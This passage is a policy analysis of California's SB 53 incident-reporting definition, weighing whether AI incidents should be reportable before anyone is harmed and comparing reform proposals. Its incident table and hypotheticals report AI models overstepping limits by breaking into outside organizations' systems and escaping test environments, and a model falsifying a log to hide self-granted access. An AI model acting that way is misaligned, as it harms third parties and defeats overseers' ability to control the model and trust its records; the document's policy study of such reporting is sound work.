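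The public accounts of the incidents below mention no deaths or injuries. Some are too brief to rule out deception.

| Incident | Nearest limb | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter the systems of three organizations during tests | Loss of control | An injury. It is also doubtful that Anthropic lost control, since the models appeared to treat the real systems as part of the exercise |
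| Meta's AI systems gain unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems | Loss of control | An injury |
| An unreleased OpenAI model leaves its test environment and posts to the software site GitHub | Loss of control, or deception if it misled OpenAI's monitoring | An injury, or evidence of deception and materially increased catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI's agents hijack a German website in May, according to a Reuters investigation that Mission Local cites | Loss of control | An injury |
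| OpenAI's models use exposed credentials to enter a few accounts on other services during separate tests | Loss of control | An injury |

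## Whether an incident should be reportable before anyone is harmed

SB 53 probably didn't oblige developers to report most of the 2026 intrusions, mainly because the public accounts mention no injuries. Newsom, several researchers and OpenAI have since called for changes to the act. The dispute is mostly about the requirement, in three of the definition's four limbs, that someone be hurt or property damaged. It also concerns the fourth limb, on deception, which doesn't require harm but does require a developer to establish several contested facts.

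### The case for the harm conditions

Requiring harm before an incident is reportable gives developers a fairly clear trigger. Doctors, police and courts routinely determine whether someone has been injured. Whether a model has become more dangerous is a matter of judgment, and two competent safety teams could disagree about it. Clarity matters because a missed report can cost a large company $1 million. Cal OES states on its reporting page that reporting needs to be mandatory, standardized and objective, and physical injury is about as objective a test as a legislature can write.

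Near misses are much harder to define than incidents that cause harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts an event as an incident if it caused real-world harm or could have done so. But the paper found no consensus definition as of July 2025 and doesn't present its own as ready for practical use. California's Legislature was revising SB 53 that summer. Almost any software fault could have hurt someone in slightly different circumstances, so a duty to report everything that "could have" caused harm would have no obvious limit.

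Harm conditions also keep the number of reports low. Cal OES must review every report developers file, and staff who receive hundreds of trivial ones might overlook a serious one. Without the injury requirement, OpenAI alone might have had to file a report for each of the 80 or more losses of control in the Attorney General's complaint. The Cal OES spokesperson who told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company may have had this problem in mind.

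Early reports could also expose security details, such as which defense failed in a theft of model weights, before the developer has repaired it. The California Legislature recognized this danger when it told Cal OES and the Attorney General to consider a developer's cybersecurity before passing reports on. The state can avoid having these details stolen from it by not collecting them.

A wider duty to report incidents that haven't harmed anyone might discourage companies from looking for them. The reporting period begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that searched its records thoroughly would have to file more reports than one that didn't. Injuries are harder to ignore because the victims may complain even if the developer doesn't investigate.

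A duty that applies only after an injury is also easier to defend politically, because nobody can call it hypothetical. In 2024, eight members of Congress from California told Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical", and the Chamber of Progress made a similar complaint about SB 53 a year later. Newsom's spokesperson Tara Gallegos has since defended the act on a different ground, telling Mission Local that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". On this view, the Legislature could sensibly start with a narrow duty and widen it as the dangers became real. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the act's thresholds when it passed.

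The Legislature may have had less principled reasons for including the harm conditions. Winshell (2025) wrote in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. Even if lobbying led to these conditions, the arguments for them could still be sound.

### The case for earlier reports

Arnold and Llerena object that if companies report only massive damage or loss of life, the government and the public will learn little that they don't already know. This objection applies mainly to the part of the definition that covers catastrophic harm, since newspapers may never cover a robot injuring one worker. Even after a disaster, the public may not know that a model was involved, and a report could establish its role. But the report would arrive too late to prevent the harm, and investigators would presumably already be questioning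 the developer.

Theft of model weights is the best example of an event worth reporting early, because outsiders can't see it happen and the developer can't take the copy back. Suppose thieves copy a model with strong hacking abilities in March and use it against a hospital in October. A report in March would give the state seven months to alert likely targets and involve federal investigators. Under SB 53, the developer doesn't have to report the theft until a patient is injured. For this reason, Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even if no harm resulted.

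Arnold and Llerena criticize the deception limb for a different reason. To apply it, a developer has to know whether the model was deceptive and whether the episode demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk, which may take weeks to investigate. They argue that incident reports are meant to produce this information, so the law shouldn't require it before anyone files a report. The Hugging Face intrusion illustrates the difficulty, because the evidence of falsified records appeared only in late August.

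They also list questions that a useful report would answer. How hard was it to escape the test environment? Did the instructions put strong pressure on the model? Had the company seen similar incidents before, and how long did it take to notice and stop this one? SB 53 doesn't expressly require answers to any of these, even when an event plainly qualifies as a critical safety incident.

### How well each side answers the other

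The argument from clarity doesn't favor every harm condition. Under the part of the definition that covers model weights, a developer must decide whether an intruder obtained the weights and also whether this led to someone's injury, perhaps months later and in another country. Removing the injury requirement would make the rule simpler, because the developer would face only the question about the intruder, which its security staff are well placed to answer.

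SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control". This rarely matters at present because most possible incidents are already excluded because they involve no injury. If the Legislature removed the injury requirement from the loss-of-control part of the definition, it would also need to define the term. Otherwise, developers would have to decide whether every ignored instruction was a loss of control.

The workload seems manageable. If ten developers each reported 80 incidents a year and an analyst at Cal OES spent five hours on each report, the 800 reports would take 4,000 hours, a little more than two full-time jobs. The state's Department of Justice expected to need eight positions under an earlier version of SB 53 that gave it the reports. But judging whether a report reveals a new danger takes expertise, and Arnold and Llerena accept that governments would need more staff and probably outside auditors.

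They suggest reducing the burden on companies by letting a developer send a short notice at once and a fuller account after it has dealt with the problem, or by letting it combine less urgent events in a periodic report. The periodic reports could go in the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers already send Cal OES, normally every three months. A stolen model would justify an immediate notice, while a model's attempt to hide a minor mistake could wait for the next summary.

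The same two-stage approach addresses much of the worry about security. A developer could tell Cal OES that someone had copied its weights on a certain date without explaining how, then add the technical details once it had fixed the weakness. SB 53 requires only a short description and exempts the report from public records requests. Defenders of the harm conditions can still reply that a records exemption doesn't stop hackers, and that Arnold and Llerena want much more detailed reports and wider sharing, which would give hackers more to steal and more places to steal it from.

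Supporters of early reporting have to explain what California would do with the information. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to inspect a developer's systems or order repairs, and Arnold and Llerena themselves expect the federal government to take the lead on serious threats to national security. The state could at least pass a report to federal agencies and warn possible victims. A developer might do both voluntarily, but SB 53 doesn't require either.

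The harm condition is hardest to defend for incidents involving model weights, where removing it would simplify the rule and give the state a useful warning. For loss of control, the condition is a reasonable substitute for a definition until the Legislature writes one. The catastrophic-risk provision needs some harm condition because it covers risks that have already materialized. Cal OES is right that SB 53 shouldn't cover every cybersecurity incident, but a law can cover the theft of a frontier model without also covering invoice fraud against an AI company.

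### Proposals to change the definition

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on what is most likely to "update the government or public's understanding of risks". They suggest including information that is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or shows a failure of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but an event could qualify without either. They would save the narrower categories in current laws for more burdensome disclosures.

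As a rule for developers, this test has a weakness much like the one Arnold and Llerena criticize in the deception limb, because a company can't easily know what the government already understands. It might also exclude the eightieth escape from a test environment because such escapes are already understood, even though the total could be the most important fact. And a surprising test result might qualify by itself, which would bring back much of the danger-threshold limb that the Legislature deleted in September 2025. The test makes more sense as guidance for an agency that writes a list of reportable events. They want an agency to have limited power to refine the requirements, partly because some events will become less important to report once people understand them.

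OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047. In August 2026, however, the company called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). OpenAI's proposal included a duty to monitor for serious incidents, such as intrusions involving third parties.

A duty to monitor would help with the incentive problem, because a company could no longer avoid reports by not looking for incidents. But it wouldn't by itself make any more events reportable. If a developer noticed within an hour that its agent had broken into another company, it still wouldn't have to report the break-in unless someone was injured or another part of the definition applied. A duty to monitor and a wider definition would work better together than either would alone.

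#### The September order and the November recommendations

Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 directing the Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES, bring together experts and recommend changes to state law, including to the definition, within two months. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists among the possible changes updating the definition to include "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack". CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) quotes a slightly different phrase, "a range of loss-of-control incidents", which does not specify how minor an incident could be and still count.

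SB 53's definition already covers loss of control, but only when it causes injury, so the request makes sense only as a proposal to relax or remove that requirement. The administration's position had also changed. Cal OES had defended the act's limited scope, but by mid-September the governor wanted such an intrusion to be reportable.

The experts included Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and regulation. Newsom presented the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in Washington on 18 November. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists wider incident reporting among the recommendations. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*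 (2026) explains that companies would have to disclose loss-of-control scenarios such as the Hugging Face intrusion.

The panel also recommended that developers report critical safety incidents within 48 hours. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, they would have 24 hours to report imminent catastrophic risks. Unlike SB 53's existing 24-hour rule, this limit might apply to events outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident. If so, a developer whose model had gained control of a hospital's drug pumps might have to warn the state before a patient was hurt.

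A shorter deadline and a wider definition would work well together only if the new triggers were simple. Within 48 hours, a developer can usually say that an agent entered another company's servers, but it may not know whether the agent's conduct demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena would reserve rapid reports for a small number of severe incidents and allow more time for many others, including intrusions like the one at Hugging Face.

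#### The Carnegie report and recent bills

In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents involving unauthorized access to become more frequent and consequential as AI improves. They argue that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about "serious incidents", but this sets a goal more than it defines which incidents count. The theft of a model could be a serious incident before anyone uses the model. However, the report's summary also refers to governments receiving reports "when models cause serious harm", which is compatible with SB 53's present approach.

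Newsom had also recently signed two related bills, and the September order accelerated their implementation. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. These assessors and auditors could help uncover incidents, but neither bill addresses the harm conditions.

### Three events under the proposals

The table applies the proposals to three hypothetical events involving frontier models. In the weight theft, an intruder copies a model's weights, but nobody has yet used the copy to hurt anyone. In the intrusion, an agent escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company's servers, causing $2 million in damage but no injuries. The agent does not try to hide its actions. In the deception case, a model doing ordinary work for its developer falsifies a log to conceal that it had given itself wider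 access to a research computer. The developer's staff disagree about whether this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

| Rule | Silent weight theft | Intrusion into a third party | Deception found in internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | Not reportable | Not reportable | Depends on the disputed increase in risk |
| Arnold and Llerena's test | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
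| OpenAI's duty to monitor, by itself | Not reportable | Not reportable, though the developer would have to watch for it | Same as SB 53 |
| The change sought in Newsom's September order | Probably not reportable | Reportable | Same as SB 53, unless the wider access amounts to a loss of control |
| The November recommendations on loss of control | Probably not reportable | Reportable, within 48 hours | Same as SB 53, unless the wider access amounts to a loss of control |

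Newsom's proposals respond to the Hugging Face intrusion and may not cover weight theft. After a human thief copies the weights, the developer can still direct and stop its own running model, so on the most natural reading it hasn't lost control. The Legislature could therefore require a report when an agent briefly escapes and does little damage, but not when a foreign intelligence service steals the model's weights. It could avoid this by also deleting the injury requirement from the clause on model weights, which would restore the wording of July 2025.

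How the intrusion is classified depends on who directed it. If a customer had used the model to attack the other company, and the model had followed every instruction, nobody would have lost control of it. Arnold and Llerena's test might still require a report, for example if the model had shown hacking abilities that its developer didn't know about.

For deception, their approach removes the dispute about catastrophic risk but could also cover a model that hides a skipped spelling check. The Legislature could instead keep the risk requirement and lower the standard of proof, so that a developer had to report once it reasonably believed the risk had increased. SB 1047 used a reasonable-belief standard to start its 72-hour reporting period. Under that standard, the developer in the hypothetical case would probably have to report the falsified log while its staff still debated what it meant.

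### Who can change the definition

Gallegos's claim that SB 53 "was designed to be updated" is only partly true of the incident definition. On signing the act, the Governor of California (2025) announced that the Department of Technology would recommend "appropriate updates to the law" every year. But the department can only recommend changes, and while it must review the definitions that determine who has to report, it doesn't have to review the definition of "critical safety incident".

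According to the California Assembly committee's analysis of July 2025, an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of "large developer" by regulation. That power didn't extend to the definition of an incident. Under the enacted law, Cal OES can only designate federal reporting standards as an alternative to California's. It could choose a standard with a wider definition of an incident, but developers could ignore it and continue to follow SB 53. The agency could also publish guidance on terms such as "loss of control", but guidance can't remove an injury requirement from a statute.

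The act's own reporting system may produce little evidence for revising the definition. If hardly any events qualify, the annual report from Cal OES will contain very little, and legislators could conclude that the industry is safe when the definition is just narrow. So far, the evidence for a change has come mostly from voluntary disclosures, outside investigators, journalists and the Attorney General.

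Only the Legislature can change the four parts of the definition, unless voters do so through a ballot measure, which is unlikely. An executive order can't amend a statute, and the November recommendations aren't binding without legislative approval, according to UA.News. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to act quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). An amendment in California wouldn't change the identical definitions in New York and Illinois, so developers might have to apply different definitions to the same event.

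Even if the Legislature passed a bill to remove SB 53's injury requirements in the spring of 2027, it would normally not take effect until 1 January 2028. The Legislature can make a bill effective immediately by passing it as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 53 received 59 and 29 on its final votes, but it already included the injury requirements by then, and a bill to remove them could lose some of that support.
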